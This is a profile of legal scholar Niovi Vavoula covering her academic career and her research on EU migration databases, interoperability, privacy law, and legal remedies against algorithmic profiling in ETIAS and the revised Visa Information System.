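# Niovi Vavoula: academic career, research on EU migration databases and advisory work

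## Education, academic posts and the EU systems Vavoula studies

Niovi Vavoula, a legal scholar trained in Greece and Britain, holds the Chair in Cyber Policy at the University of Luxembourg. She works on EU migration, criminal and data-protection law, especially the databases in which the EU keeps records of third-country nationals (people who are not citizens of an EU member state). There are six databases, some running and some still in preparation, which officials call large-scale IT systems. They cover asylum seekers, visa applicants, tourists and people with criminal convictions.

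Her work matters to the regulation of AI at borders because any AI tool that sorts travellers will draw on these records. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), one of the six, is meant to vet visa-free travellers before they set out. According to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, eu-LISA, the EU agency that maintains the databases, has announced that it will permit AI in ETIAS. Nobody has settled how it will be used, and Vavoula has warned that "all options are open". What such a tool may lawfully do depends on whose data the EU may store, which officials may consult it and how a person can contest the result. Vavoula was writing about those questions years before the EU had an AI Act.

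### Career

Vavoula received her first law degree from the National and Kapodistrian University of Athens in 2008. Before starting her doctorate, she volunteered in the legal department of the Greek Council for Refugees and interned on the Greek desk of Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between national judicial authorities. Much of her later research concerns the overlap between asylum and criminal justice, the fields of these two placements.

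She moved to London to study European law at Queen Mary University of London, where she completed a master's degree in 2011 and won the award for the best student in that specialism. She did her doctorate there from 2012 to 2017 and passed without corrections. Her thesis, *Immigration and Privacy in the Law of the EU*, became the basis of her 2022 monograph. In 2017 and 2018 she was a postdoctoral research assistant at Queen Mary and taught EU law at the London School of Economics. Queen Mary made her Lecturer in Migration and Security in 2018 and Senior Lecturer in 2022, according to the University of Luxembourg's *Niovi Vavoula joins FDEF as an Associate Professor* (2024).

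Vavoula has been Associate Professor and Chair in Cyber Policy in the University of Luxembourg's Department of Law since February 2024. The Directorate of Defence, part of Luxembourg's foreign ministry, funds the chair. According to the university's *Chair in Cyber Policy*, the chair's purpose is to assess the risks of society's digital transformation and find policy and regulatory tools to reduce them. The work includes research, teaching and public outreach, with particular attention to laws that affect the security of cyberspace. This remit is broader than migration, and the funder is presumably interested in security, but Vavoula has continued to publish on migrants' rights since taking the post.

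Vavoula has been Associate Editor of the *New Journal of European Criminal Law* since 2014 and has co-edited two of its special issues, which featured work by new voices in the field. She was a visiting scholar at the Université Libre de Bruxelles in 2014, and at George Washington University and the European University Institute in 2022. According to the University of Luxembourg, the Society of Legal Scholars gave her a grant in April 2021 to study the AI that the United States and Canada use in immigration, and she went to George Washington as a grantee of the same society. A second award, in December 2021, was for a project on digital regulation in the EU and the UK and on transatlantic data transfers.

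Her networks are also divided between migration and crime. She belongs to the Odysseus network of immigration and asylum lawyers and to the European Criminal Law Academic Network. From September 2019 to May 2022, she and the migration lawyer Violeta Moreno-Lax coordinated the British part of MAPS, an EU-funded network on migration and asylum policy. She was also a member of EUCROSS, a network on the EU's place in the global order, from 2017 to 2021, and of a group on criminal-justice cooperation between Britain and Ireland after Brexit.

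### Three strands of research

In her profile at Queen Mary University of London, Vavoula divides her research into three strands. The largest is the digitalisation of immigration control. It covers the six databases, the links between them, and their effect on private life, data protection, equal treatment and the right to a court. A second strand deals with personal data in police work. It covers Europol, the EU's police agency; the exchange of DNA data and criminal records between national forces; and the use of private companies as sources, such as airlines that hand over passenger records or telecoms firms that keep data on calls. Both strands include facial recognition and algorithmic profiling, which rates a person's risk from traits shared with groups of earlier travellers.

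The third strand is the criminalisation of irregular migration, meaning the use of criminal law against people who enter or stay without permission and against those who help them, including humanitarian workers. Her 2019 commentary *Criminalisation of Irregular Migration in the EU*, for example, discusses a judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU.

The case concerned Mr El Dridi, an Algerian who had entered Italy irregularly and never held a valid residence permit. The Italian authorities issued an expulsion decree against him in 2004 and, in 2010, a deportation order based on it that gave him five days to leave. He stayed, and the authorities arrested him that September. A court in Trento sentenced him to a year in prison for disobeying the order, an offence that carried one to four years. The appeal court asked the Court of Justice whether such a sentence was compatible with the Return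 Directive, the 2008 EU law on removing people who have no right to stay.

Under the Directive, a state first issues a return decision and normally allows between seven and thirty days for voluntary departure. If the person does not leave, the state may enforce removal. It may detain the person in a specialised facility for up to eighteen months, but only if no milder measure would be enough. Italy had tried to avoid these rules by making irregular entry and stay offences in themselves, since Article 2 lets states exclude people whose return is a criminal penalty or follows from one. On Italy's reading of Article 2, almost every irregular migrant in the country would have fallen outside the Directive's protection.

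The Court ruled in April 2011 that a state may not imprison someone solely for staying after a return order while the removal process is under way. The state must keep trying to carry out the order, and a prison term would delay the departure the Directive is meant to bring about. Italy had not put the Directive into national law, but the Directive's articles on detention were clear enough for Mr El Dridi to rely on them directly.

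Vavoula treats the judgment as a victory for irregular migrants, and as the first in which an EU immigration law limited member states' power to punish. She also emphasises the Court's insistence that the Directive be read in the light of fundamental rights. The victory is narrow, though, because the ban on prison rests mainly on the argument that prison hinders removal. States may still use criminal law, consistently with the Directive, once coercive measures have failed to remove the person. The ruling therefore gives migrants much less protection after the state has tried and failed to deport them. Vavoula has returned to the subject, most recently with the asylum lawyer Evangelia Tsourdi in a chapter of a volume they edited with Valsamis Mitsilegas, *Intertwining Criminal Justice and Immigration Control in the EU* (2025).

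### Why the EU built shared databases

The databases central to her first strand of research go back to the removal of border checks. In 1985 France, West Germany and the Benelux countries agreed at Schengen to abolish checks at their common borders. Anyone let in by one country could then travel on to the others, even if one of those had expelled them or was looking for them. As Vavoula explains in *Databases for Non-EU Nationals and the Right to Private Life*, a 2020 book chapter, the governments responded with "compensatory measures": common rules on external borders, short-stay visas and asylum, and shared records to make the rules work.

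The first of these records was the Schengen Information System (SIS), a database of alerts that began operating in 1995. A border guard in one country enters a traveller's details and learns whether another country has, for example, banned the person from entry or asked for their arrest. If so, a national office open day and night supplies more information. Police also use the SIS, and it covers EU citizens too, but in practice alerts on third-country nationals dominated it.

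Eurodac began operating in 2003 to help apply the EU's Dublin rules, which make a single member state responsible for each asylum claim, often the one the person entered first. To find out where an applicant has been before, officials take their fingerprints and compare them with prints sent by other countries. Eurodac originally held no names or nationalities. It keeps asylum seekers' prints for ten years. For people caught crossing a border irregularly, the period was first two years, then eighteen months, and has been five years since new rules took effect in June 2026.

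The attacks of 11 September 2001 led governments to treat visas as a matter of internal security. This resulted in the Visa Information System (VIS), whose rollout took until February 2016. VIS keeps the data of every applicant for a short-stay visa, including those who are refused, and by September 2017 it held more than 49 million applications. The second version of the SIS, which started in 2013, added fingerprints and photographs. That year the EU also adopted rules that gave police access to Eurodac in cases of terrorism and serious crime.

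The EU hesitated over the remaining group, visitors who need no visa. In 2011 the European Commission shelved the idea of a travel authorisation for them because it judged that the security gain would not justify the cost or the collection of so much personal data. In 2013 it proposed an Entry/Exit System (EES) to register border crossings, without biometrics or police access because of doubts about proportionality, but later withdrew the proposal. The EU revived both ideas after the attacks in France in November 2015 and Belgium in March 2016. It adopted the EES in 2017, with biometrics and police access, and the travel authorisation, ETIAS, in 2018. Vavoula's argument that the attacks moved both systems forward is persuasive, because the Commission had itself judged the case for ETIAS too weak a few years earlier.

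The last of the six, ECRIS-TCN, is an index to criminal records. An official who looks up a third-country national learns which member states hold a record on that person and can then ask those states for it.

| System | People covered | Main data | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | People under an alert, such as an entry ban or arrest request | Name, nationality, type of alert, physical features, photographs, fingerprints | Since 1995 |
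| Eurodac | Asylum seekers and irregular migrants | Fingerprints; facial images and identity details under newer rules | Since 2003 |
| VIS | Applicants for short-stay visas, with their hosts and sponsors | Identity, fingerprints, photograph, purpose of travel, residence, occupation | Fully since February 2016 |
| EES | Third-country nationals on short stays, or refused entry for one | Identity, travel document, four fingerprints, facial image, entries and exits | Since 12 October 2025 |
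| ETIAS | Travellers who need no visa | Identity, contact details, travel plans, education, occupation; no biometrics | Not yet |
| ECRIS-TCN | Third-country nationals with criminal convictions | Which member states hold a record | Still in preparation in 2022 |

The newer Eurodac rules were proposed in 2016 and became law in 2024. They add facial images, lower the age for taking fingerprints from fourteen to six, and require data on people found staying irregularly to be stored in the central database. Previously, officials compared these people's fingerprints but did not store them.

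Unlike the other five systems, ETIAS exists to produce a decision about each applicant. Software compares the answers on a traveller's online form with the other databases, with a watchlist of people suspected of terrorism or serious crime, and with a set of risk indicators built from such traits as age range, sex, nationality and occupation. A match with any of these, called a hit, sends the application to officials in a member state, who decide it manually. The risk indicators can flag people whom no authority has ever had reason to notice, whereas the first two comparisons are meant to find people the authorities already know.

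### Interoperability, and what was running in late 2026

The EU built these systems separately. In the 1990s that was partly because the technology was rudimentary, but governments also presented the separation as a safeguard. It fitted purpose limitation, the data-protection rule that officials may not freely reuse data collected for one purpose for another. Interoperability links the systems so that officials can search, match and analyse their data together. Suppose a woman once applied for asylum, later obtained a visa and has now crossed the border as a tourist. Eurodac, VIS and the EES each hold a record of one of these events. If officials can combine the records, they have a history of her movements. In a 2022 interview about her book *Immigration and Privacy in the Law of the European Union*, Vavoula said she expected the systems to be linked soon and drew attention to the new uses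 that combined data would allow.

The timetable has since slipped badly. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, dates the completion of the EES rollout to 10 April 2026, but the rollout was partly complete in name only. A 150-day grace period ended on 6 September, Corry (2026) reported in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time*. Officials in Brussels had insisted that there would be no extension. They then informally let nine countries delay full biometric checks with no end date, according to Liang (2026) in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*. In early December the travel industry was still calling the airport queues "unacceptable", Cudahy (2026) reported in *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*. The EES is in use, but its biometric records are probably less complete than the law intends.

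In August 2026 the EU postponed the launch of ETIAS indefinitely, and Corry (2026), in *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*, attributed the delay to technical failures in the EES. By mid-October there was still no launch date, and Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, thought a launch in 2026 unlikely. The application portal had not opened either, but Corry (2026) reported in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* that the travel agents' association ECTAA and Frontex, the EU border agency, had already detected more than 150 fraudulent websites aimed at travellers. The profiling that Vavoula has criticised has therefore not yet been used on real applicants, and the debate about it relies on the text of the regulation and on planning documents. The Belgian organisation Ligue des droits humains has challenged Belgium's implementation of ETIAS, and the case is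 now before the Court of Justice. Statewatch expects that the case could delay the system further.

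## Research on privacy and the EU's migration databases

Vavoula judges the EU's migration databases mainly by the right to private life, guaranteed by Article 7 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In her 2017 doctoral thesis, she argued that this right protects people more fully than data-protection law, the detailed rules on how organisations handle personal records. The choice matters because officials can run a register accurately and securely even if the state had no good reason to build it. The thesis concluded that the databases were a disproportionate form of surveillance that officials could use to profile foreigners, reconstruct their routes and eventually obstruct their travel.

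### From thesis to monograph

The thesis was about 100,000 words long. Vavoula told Queen Mary University of London that the book based on it, *Immigration and Privacy in the Law of the European Union*, is three times the size because of the legislation and case law that had appeared since 2017. Brill published the 762-page book in September 2022.

Chapter 1 derives a set of privacy standards from the judgments of the European courts. Chapters 2 to 7 each explain the history and rules of one database and assess it against those standards. Chapter 8 covers interoperability. There was almost no EU case law on the privacy of these databases when Vavoula was writing, so she took her standards from judgments about other kinds of surveillance, such as telephone records and police fingerprint collections. The first chapter is therefore useful outside immigration law. It also means her conclusions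 about the databases are arguments about how a court should rule.

*European Public Law* published a review of the book in 2024. The book's publicity quotes Valsamis Mitsilegas, who calls it "ground-breaking" and the first comprehensive analysis of how immigration and privacy law interact. Mitsilegas often co-writes with Vavoula, so his praise is not independent.

### The privacy test

Vavoula set out a shorter version of the test in *The ‘Puzzle’ of EU Large-Scale Information Systems for Third-Country Nationals*, a 2020 article in the *European Law Review*. The first step is to establish whether the state has interfered with private life. Databases nearly always do, because the European Court of Human Rights treats the systematic storage of personal data as an interference even if nobody uses the data later. Passing the data to another authority is a separate interference, since more people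 then know about the person. Giving the police access to an immigration database therefore needs its own justification.

The interference must also have a basis in law, pursue a genuine objective of general interest and leave the essence of the right intact. The databases usually satisfy the first two conditions, because each has its own regulation and the courts accept border control and the fight against serious crime as legitimate aims. Vague drafting causes trouble later, though, because nobody can judge whether a measure is necessary for a purpose that the law has not defined.

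Most of the dispute is about necessity and proportionality, meaning whether the measure answers a real need and collects no more than that need requires. Vavoula relies heavily on *Digital Rights Ireland*, a 2014 judgment in which the Court of Justice annulled an EU directive on storing telecommunications records. The directive covered practically the entire population, whether or not people had any link to serious crime. The Court also said that a court or an independent administrative body must review police requests before officers see the data. In *Schwarz*, by contrast, it accepted two fingerprints in EU passports, partly because the passport stays with its holder. Vavoula points out that people lose this control over their prints when a central database holds them, and that the chance of a false match grows with the number of people in the database.

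Opinion 1/15, a 2017 ruling on sending air passengers' records to Canada, only partly supports Vavoula's argument. The Court held that after passengers had left Canada, it could keep data only on particular people, on the basis of objective evidence. Vavoula applies this to the EES and ETIAS, which keep records for years after a visitor's departure. But the Court also accepted that Canada could receive data on every passenger before arrival, for security and border checks, which makes it hard to argue that recording all travellers is unlawful in itself.

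The last part of the test is purpose limitation, a rule from data-protection law, which Vavoula sees as reinforcing the right to private life rather than replacing it. The rule allows officials to reuse data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Legislators have added purposes to the databases so often that she doubts whether any new purpose would now count as incompatible.

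### Eurodac, from asylum register to migration database

Eurodac began with the narrow purpose of helping to establish which country should handle an asylum claim. For example, if Greek officials fingerprint a man caught crossing the border irregularly and he later applies for asylum in France, the French authorities can check his prints against Eurodac, learn that he entered through Greece, and ask Greece to deal with his claim. Under the original rules, officials could compare a border-crosser's stored prints only with those of people who later applied for asylum. Vavoula accepts that there was a case for such a register, though she has reservations about including border-crossers.

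She was more critical of how long Eurodac kept the prints. It stored those of border-crossers for eighteen months, although the country of first entry stopped being responsible for an asylum claim after twelve. The ten-year period for asylum seekers was never properly justified, and the Council, which represents the member states, ignored a European Parliament proposal to halve it.

Vavoula also argues that Eurodac cannot be more necessary than the Dublin rules it supports. Between 2008 and 2012, only about a quarter of requests to transfer an asylum seeker led to a transfer, and transfers took place in around 3% of European asylum cases. It is difficult to justify fingerprinting every asylum seeker for a system that transfers so few of them, although these figures are old and a government could reply that better records are needed because the rules are badly enforced.

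The 2013 rules on police access took effect in July 2015. They let police forces and Europol search Eurodac, for instance with fingerprints from a crime scene. Parliament agreed to the rules only after four legislative proposals. Officers first had to search national databases, those of other member states and the VIS. They also needed reasonable grounds to believe that the search would substantially help in a specific case, and a "verifying authority" had to confirm that they met the conditions.

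Vavoula's 2015 chapter on this reform is subtitled *Are Asylum Seekers Treated as Suspected Criminals?*, and she has since cited it for the view that the justification for police access was fragile. Her most convincing objection is that the verifying authority may belong to the same organisation as the officers who want the data. *Digital Rights Ireland* explicitly requires that authority to be a court or an independent body.

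In 2016 the European Commission proposed to use Eurodac for "wider immigration purposes", including the return of people with no right to stay. Parliament and Council reached a deal in 2018 but did not adopt it, because they could not agree on the other asylum laws in the same package. In 2020 the Commission amended the proposal to turn Eurodac into a "common European database" for several policies. In *Transforming Eurodac from 2016 to the New Pact*, a study for the refugee council ECRE, Vavoula (2020) assessed both versions and counted seven purposes in the later one.

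One of these purposes was to identify people staying irregularly so that states could take "appropriate measures". The text did not define these measures, and Vavoula strongly doubted that the EU needed a larger Eurodac to carry out returns. She also rejected the argument that irregular migrants' data should be stored for five years because an entry ban can last that long. She argued that officials should instead delete each person's record when that person's own ban expires.

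Lowering the fingerprinting age to six raised a similar problem. Supporters said it would help find missing children and reunite families, but neither aim was among the purposes listed in the proposal. The negotiating texts did not clearly forbid officials from coercing a child who refused. The negotiators also weakened the limits on police access. Under the 2013 rules, the system blocked a refugee's prints from police searches three years after recognition. Under the new text, police could search the prints until they were deleted, and Vavoula noted that nobody had shown why refugees should still interest the police after those three years.

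The 2020 version introduced automatic links between all records of the same person, so that the EU could count asylum applicants as well as applications. Vavoula understood the reason for this, but recommended that each link be deleted along with the record and that officials see only the data they need for their task. She was more worried about a new "security flag" for people who appear to be a threat after a rapid check at the border. The flag records an official's quick judgement, which no document can confirm, but it can affect a person's asylum claim and their chance of relocation to another member state. She recommended that the authorities tell people about the flag.

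In the study, Vavoula also welcomed clearer information for those registered and more child-friendly procedures, and she acknowledged that checking faces and fingerprints together makes matches more accurate. But an accurate match can still lead to a wrong decision if the record behind it is wrong. She described a Cameroonian man whom France tried to transfer to Spain in 2016 because Eurodac listed him as an asylum applicant there. Other documents showed that Spain had only caught him entering irregularly, and a court in Nantes annulled the transfer. In a Dutch case, an Eritrean girl said she was fifteen, but Italy had registered her as an adult. The Dutch Council of State ruled in 2019 that the authorities could rely on the Italian registration unless she proved it wrong, and found that she had not.

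Vavoula (2023) returned to the subject in *Focus on Eurodac*, with recommendations for the final negotiations. Parliament and Council reached a basic agreement that December, according to *The Transformation of Eurodac from an Asylum Tool into an Immigration Database* on the EU Migration Law Blog.

The result was Regulation 2024/1358, which is now in force. It includes most of what she opposed, such as the fingerprinting of six-year-olds and the ten-year storage period for asylum seekers. It also lists protecting children and producing statistics among Eurodac's purposes. Vavoula had complained that earlier texts pursued both aims without stating them, but she also thought the system already had too many purposes. Her description of the overall change is not controversial. In *Managing migration through data*, a paper for the European Policy Centre think tank, Jacob (2025) expects Eurodac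 to become the "operational backbone" of EU migration management.

### Risk, the panopticon and the banopticon

Vavoula uses social theory to explain why the databases keep growing, and the main idea in her book is risk. A risk concerns something that may never happen, yet it gives governments a reason to act now. For example, most visa applicants will never commit a crime, but the authorities store every applicant's fingerprints in case one of them does. Governments also treat risks as something to manage continuously, so there is no obvious point at which they have enough information.

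The panopticon was a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in 1791, in which a guard at the centre could see every prisoner without being seen. The philosopher Michel Foucault made it a metaphor for surveillance in general, in which people who know that someone may be watching start to discipline themselves. Dennis Broeders applied it to the EU's databases but saw their aim as "not to get them in line, but to get them out". Didier Bigo's term "banopticon" goes further in this direction. It means surveillance that lets most people pass and singles out certain groups for exclusion.

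Bigo describes surveillance of selected groups, whereas Vavoula objects that the databases will soon cover almost every third-country national. She reconciles the two ideas by treating mass data collection as a means of deciding whom to keep out. This describes the entry bans in the SIS well, but it fits the EES less well, because the EES records millions of visitors whom no state wants to exclude. Whether a database is lawful still depends on the privacy test rather than on a metaphor.

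### The argument over interoperability

The test is hardest to apply to the links between the databases. In May 2019, the EU adopted two regulations on interoperability, which provide for four tools. A search portal lets an official query several databases at once. A biometric matching service stores templates, compact digital representations of fingerprints and faces. A common identity repository holds a file of identity details and biometrics on each person registered in any of the systems except the SIS. A multiple-identity detector links records that seem to concern the same person and flags suspected fraud.

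After the attacks of 2015 and 2016, the Commission argued for these tools on the grounds that the "fragmentation" of the databases could "lead to blind spots notably for law enforcement authorities". It said that a common pool of information, with security checks at the point of entry, would prevent terrorist networks from exploiting the gaps. The tools would also expose people using several identities, speed up checks on honest travellers and simplify police access. EU Migration Law Blog's *Interoperability and Interstate Trust* records that the Commission expected public trust to grow as EU citizens became safer. Officials also insisted that no authority would gain access to data it could not already consult.

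In *Interoperability of EU Information Systems*, published in *European Public Law*, Vavoula (2020) replied that this assurance was incomplete, because the same officials would be using the data in new ways. For example, the detector uses Eurodac records to look for identity fraud, which was not among Eurodac's purposes at the time. *Interoperability Between EU Policing and Migration Databases*, an article in the same issue, likewise describes a "paradigm shift" for purpose limitation. Member states also choose which authorities have access. Vavoula found that Bulgaria had designated its State Agency for National Security for access to Eurodac, although the rules exclude intelligence services.

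Article 20 of the regulations allows another new use of the repository. If national law permits, police may take the fingerprints of anyone over twelve during an identity check and search the repository with them. The final text limits this to situations such as a missing document or doubts about someone's identity. Vavoula thinks these limits are too loose, because the permitted aims include "a high level of security" and there is no cap on how often police may carry out these checks. She expects officers to stop people who look foreign, including EU citizens.

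The regulations also change how police consult the databases when investigating serious crime. Officers need prior authorisation to open a record on someone, but not to find out which systems hold one. Vavoula objects that knowing which system holds a record already reveals something private, such as that the person has sought asylum. She also doubts that a verifying authority will refuse access once it knows that a record exists. Her article *Consultation of EU Immigration Databases for Law Enforcement Purposes*, published the same year, examines the subject at greater length.

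The Commission argued for this change on the grounds that the old procedure was slow and cumbersome. Vavoula responds that few member states used it much. Eight made almost 28,000 police searches of the VIS between 2015 and 2017, but three of them accounted for 83%. In 2018 nine states made only 296 searches of Eurodac. She asks how authorities that hardly use the procedure can demand its reform.

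This part of her reply is weak, because a cumbersome procedure may be one reason for low use. Of the 296 Eurodac searches, 201 found a match, although the statistics do not show whether a match helped to solve a case. Vavoula makes a stronger point when she says that the Commission gave no examples of access that came too late or that a verifying authority had wrongly refused. The Commission had to show that the change was necessary.

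The Commission has the stronger argument on identity fraud. If a woman applies for a visa under one name and for asylum under another, neither database can reveal this on its own, even if, as Vavoula says, the existing systems can already identify people. Vavoula's more serious point concerns data quality. Officials once suspended quality checks in the VIS to speed up registration, and bad records stay in the system for years. If the detector links bad records, it may mark an honest traveller as a fraud. Au-Yong Oliveira likewise notes in *Recent developments of interoperability in the EU* that the scheme presupposes fully trustworthy data.

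Vavoula also objects that the search portal adds efficiency without closing a real gap. This objection is weaker, because she accepts that the portal does not create a new database.

Her most far-reaching claim is that the identity repository amounts to unlawful mass surveillance. Each database covers only some foreigners and might therefore be lawful under Opinion 1/15. The repository combines them, so she compares it to the blanket storage the Court condemned in *Digital Rights Ireland*. She calls the result a "pan-gnosticon", from the Greek for "all" and "knowledge". She had already used the term in *Interoperability of European Centralised Databases* on the EU Migration Law Blog.

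The comparison is open to doubt. Telephone records show whom people contact and when, whereas the repository holds identity details and biometrics and indicates where more information is stored. But people cannot change their fingerprints, and a record in Eurodac reveals something about a person's past. Vavoula's argument also draws support from the Commission's earlier position. In 2010 the Commission wrote that a single overarching system would be "a gross and illegitimate restriction" of privacy, and Teresa Quintel, another scholar of the databases, has called the Commission's change of mind a "Copernican Revolution". Vavoula concedes that the Commission was then discussing a single system built from scratch, but she thinks the repository comes close to one.

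### From privacy to the rule of law

Some of Vavoula's objections concern how the EU makes law rather than privacy. In her ECRE study she noted that the 2020 proposal was the third to revise Eurodac without a prior impact assessment, and that no consolidated text of the 2018 deal was available. Mitsilegas had proposed combining the two kinds of objection by treating the problems of interoperability as problems for the rule of law. On this view, the rule of law covers both how legislation is applied and how it is made, which should be transparent and democratic.

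Guild, Mitsilegas and Vavoula apply this approach to border control as a whole in *Lawless Borders*, which Bristol University Press published on 24 July 2025. They argue that Western states increasingly try to stop migrants before they reach the border, and that this preventive control undermines the rule of law. The databases fit the argument because visa and travel-authorisation checks take place before departure. The argument also covers practices that a privacy test hardly touches, such as border violence and the weak oversight of Frontex, which occupy three chapters. The disadvantage is that "the rule of law" is a looser standard than proportionality, for which the courts have developed fairly specific requirements.

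Didier Bigo, whose concept of the banopticon Vavoula had borrowed, praises the book as a "brilliant synthesis", but he has worked with Guild and Vavoula on a research project about access to the databases. The last part of the book is about technology. Chapter 8 covers the large-scale IT systems, and chapter 9 covers "algorithmization", the book's term for the use of automation and AI in border management.

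## Algorithmic profiling, legal remedies and the AI Act

ETIAS and the revised Visa Information System (VIS) will use records of past travellers to predict what new applicants might do. In April 2026, the *Common Market Law Review* published *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Vavoula and Alexandra Karaiskou, a doctoral researcher at the European University Institute. The paper examines whether a person flagged by the software can effectively challenge a refusal. The right at stake is the right to an effective remedy before a court under Article 47 of the EU Charter.

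### One application to ETIAS

Suppose Ana, a 24-year-old hotel worker from Cali, Colombia, wants to spend two weeks in Madrid. Colombians need no visa for short stays, so once ETIAS is running she will apply online for travel authorisation. She will enter her name, address, passport details, level of education and occupation. She must also disclose any criminal convictions, travel to conflict zones and past orders to leave a country, and the system will record her IP address.

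The software begins with data matching. It searches for Ana in the EU's databases, in Europol's data, in two Interpol databases of travel documents and on the ETIAS watchlist. It finds no record of her.

Next, the software compares her with screening rules produced by algorithmic profiling. The Commission first specifies the security, migration and epidemic risks, using statistics on overstays and refusals and information from member states and health bodies. The ETIAS Central Unit, part of Frontex, then writes rules that combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, education and occupation. For example, if many young hotel workers from Cali have overstayed, a rule can flag the next one who applies. The authorities must review the risks and indicators at least every six months.

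If Ana's application matches nothing, ETIAS issues the authorisation automatically. If it matches a rule, the Central Unit verifies the hit and forwards the application to a national unit. That unit must refuse applicants who match certain SIS alerts. After any other hit, its officers must assess the risk individually, and they may ask for documents or, in exceptional cases, an interview. If they refuse, Ana receives a standard form by email and can appeal in the member state that made the decision.

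The revised VIS will treat applicants for short-stay visas much as ETIAS treats its applicants, with three main differences. Consular officials examine every application, so nobody receives a visa automatically. Member states keep the tasks that the Central Unit performs in ETIAS. VIS also compares fingerprints and facial images. Its screening rules leave out education but add the purpose of travel, the country of destination and the country of first entry.

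It is unclear how much of this will involve AI, because the regulations never use the term. Karaiskou and Vavoula cite an unpublished 2022 report by the database agency eu-LISA. According to the report, AI could search for patterns in a shared statistical repository that draws on ETIAS, VIS and the Entry/Exit System. Officials could then use those patterns to write screening rules.

### False hits and human review

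A screening rule records a correlation across a group, which is weak evidence about any one member. Suppose that 5% of the travellers who fit Ana's profile overstay, against 1% of all travellers. The difference is real, but 95 of every 100 people the rule flags would have gone home on time. Karaiskou and Vavoula therefore expect many false hits. They also expect discrimination, since the rules use sex, age and nationality directly, and a combination of city and occupation can reveal social origin. A government could defend the use of nationality on the grounds that visa policy already distinguishes between nationalities, but that defence would not cover sex or social origin.

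The article cites two earlier tools. Britain's Home Office used one to rate visa applications green, amber or red, and withdrew it in 2020 after campaigners took legal action over alleged discrimination. New Zealand's government stopped using the other, which prioritised deportations, after evidence emerged that it targeted Indian students. The article describes both as "found to be discriminatory", which overstates the British case because the government withdrew the tool before a court had ruled.

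Data matching produces a different kind of error because it depends on the accuracy of the records. Eurodac's registration numbers cannot be changed, so an official who makes a mistake has to register the person again, and a later search then returns two hits. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found misspelt names and wrong nationalities in the SIS and VIS. Some member states entered SIS alerts in bulk after terrorist attacks. Some governments have used Interpol notices to pursue political opponents abroad, so a dissident could trigger a hit because of a notice from the government they are trying to escape.

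Both the ETIAS and the VIS rules forbid officials to decide automatically on the basis of a screening-rule hit, so software alone cannot refuse anyone. In *Afterword* (2025), the closing post of a symposium on the legal site Verfassungsblog, Vavoula accepts that human review is a significant safeguard but describes three ways it can fail. Reviewers tend to favour a machine's suggestion (automation bias). They may follow it more readily when it confirms their own prejudices (selective adherence). They may also give too much weight to the first piece of evidence they see, which will usually be the hit (anchoring).

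The research behind these claims comes from other settings, and nobody has yet reviewed a real ETIAS hit, so the size of the effect is unknown. But the design of ETIAS makes the problem more likely. Officers will see only the applicants whom the software has flagged, without ordinary cases for comparison. A screening-rule hit also gives them little to verify. They can confirm that Ana is 24 and works in a hotel, but not that she will overstay. They can, however, check whether a SIS alert concerns her. The human-review defence is therefore more convincing for data matching than for profiling.

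Karaiskou and Vavoula add that the regulations require an individual assessment but do not require officers to base it on facts about the applicant or on standard criteria. An officer could satisfy the rule with a superficial review.

### What a refused traveller can do

If the national unit refuses Ana, data-protection law lets her see the data held on her and ask for corrections or deletion. She can write to either the Central Unit or the national unit, which must reply within 30 days. She can then complain to a national data-protection authority, or to the European Data Protection Supervisor if her complaint is about the Central Unit. She can also go to court.

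Karaiskou and Vavoula welcome direct access to an EU body, which is new for these databases and could help applicants who mistype something on the form. They worry that the Central Unit will pass requests on to national units if it receives many of them. It is also unclear how an applicant would challenge the Central Unit's refusal to correct a record.

Few people use such rights at present. According to Karaiskou and Vavoula, the authorities received only a few dozen requests for access to VIS data from late 2011 to the end of 2015. When the Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed about 570 visa applicants, only 11% recalled receiving information about data processing through the application form. A more basic difficulty for someone flagged by a profile is that the data may be accurate. Ana has nothing to correct, because ETIAS has recorded her age, nationality and job accurately.

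Her other option is to appeal against the refusal itself, and for that she needs to know the reasons. In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, a 2020 judgment about two visa refusals, the Court of Justice held that officials must give the essence of their reasons as well as the ground they chose from a list.

The June 2022 judgment in *Ligue des droits humains*, on the EU directive under which states check air passengers' booking data, added requirements for automated screening. The Court held that people must be able to understand how the assessment criteria and the programs work, so that they can decide whether to go to court "with full knowledge of the relevant facts". Authorities need not reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure, but in court the judge and the person concerned must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence. For the person concerned, there is an exception where State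 security is threatened. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review, which limits the kind of AI that similar systems could use.

The judgment's reasoning applies quite naturally to ETIAS, which was not at issue in the case but also compares travellers with criteria set in advance. *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains*, a two-part post that Vavoula co-wrote in May 2023, called the ETIAS Regulation one of the directive's "spiritual successors".

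The ETIAS refusal form comes closer to meeting these judgments than the visa form does. It indicates whether certain SIS alerts or another state's objection led to the refusal, and officers must fill in a free-text box. But Ana could still learn only that she is an "illegal immigration risk". The officer does not have to mention a screening rule, and the rules are secret so that applicants cannot manipulate their answers. The general information for the public does not have to mention profiling either. Ana might send proof of her job with her appeal without knowing that the job helped to trigger the hit.

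The visa form is worse. It has 17 boxes, four of which could conceal a hit from a risk profile, and officials do not appear to have to fill in the section for additional remarks. Karaiskou and Vavoula conclude that access to the courts appears to be "blocked" for these applicants. This seems too strong, because *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* binds consulates regardless of the form. A refused applicant could rely on that judgment to demand better reasons, although they would need money and a lawyer to do so from abroad.

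The authors propose that the explanation depend on the type of hit. After a match with a database, officials should name the database and, where its rules allow, the member state that entered the record. After a match with a profile, they should explain in plain language the general logic of the system and the particular hit, and state the facts and law that the reviewing officer considered. The visa form should disclose any automated processing in the same way. The authors also want guidelines on which ETIAS unit handles which requests.

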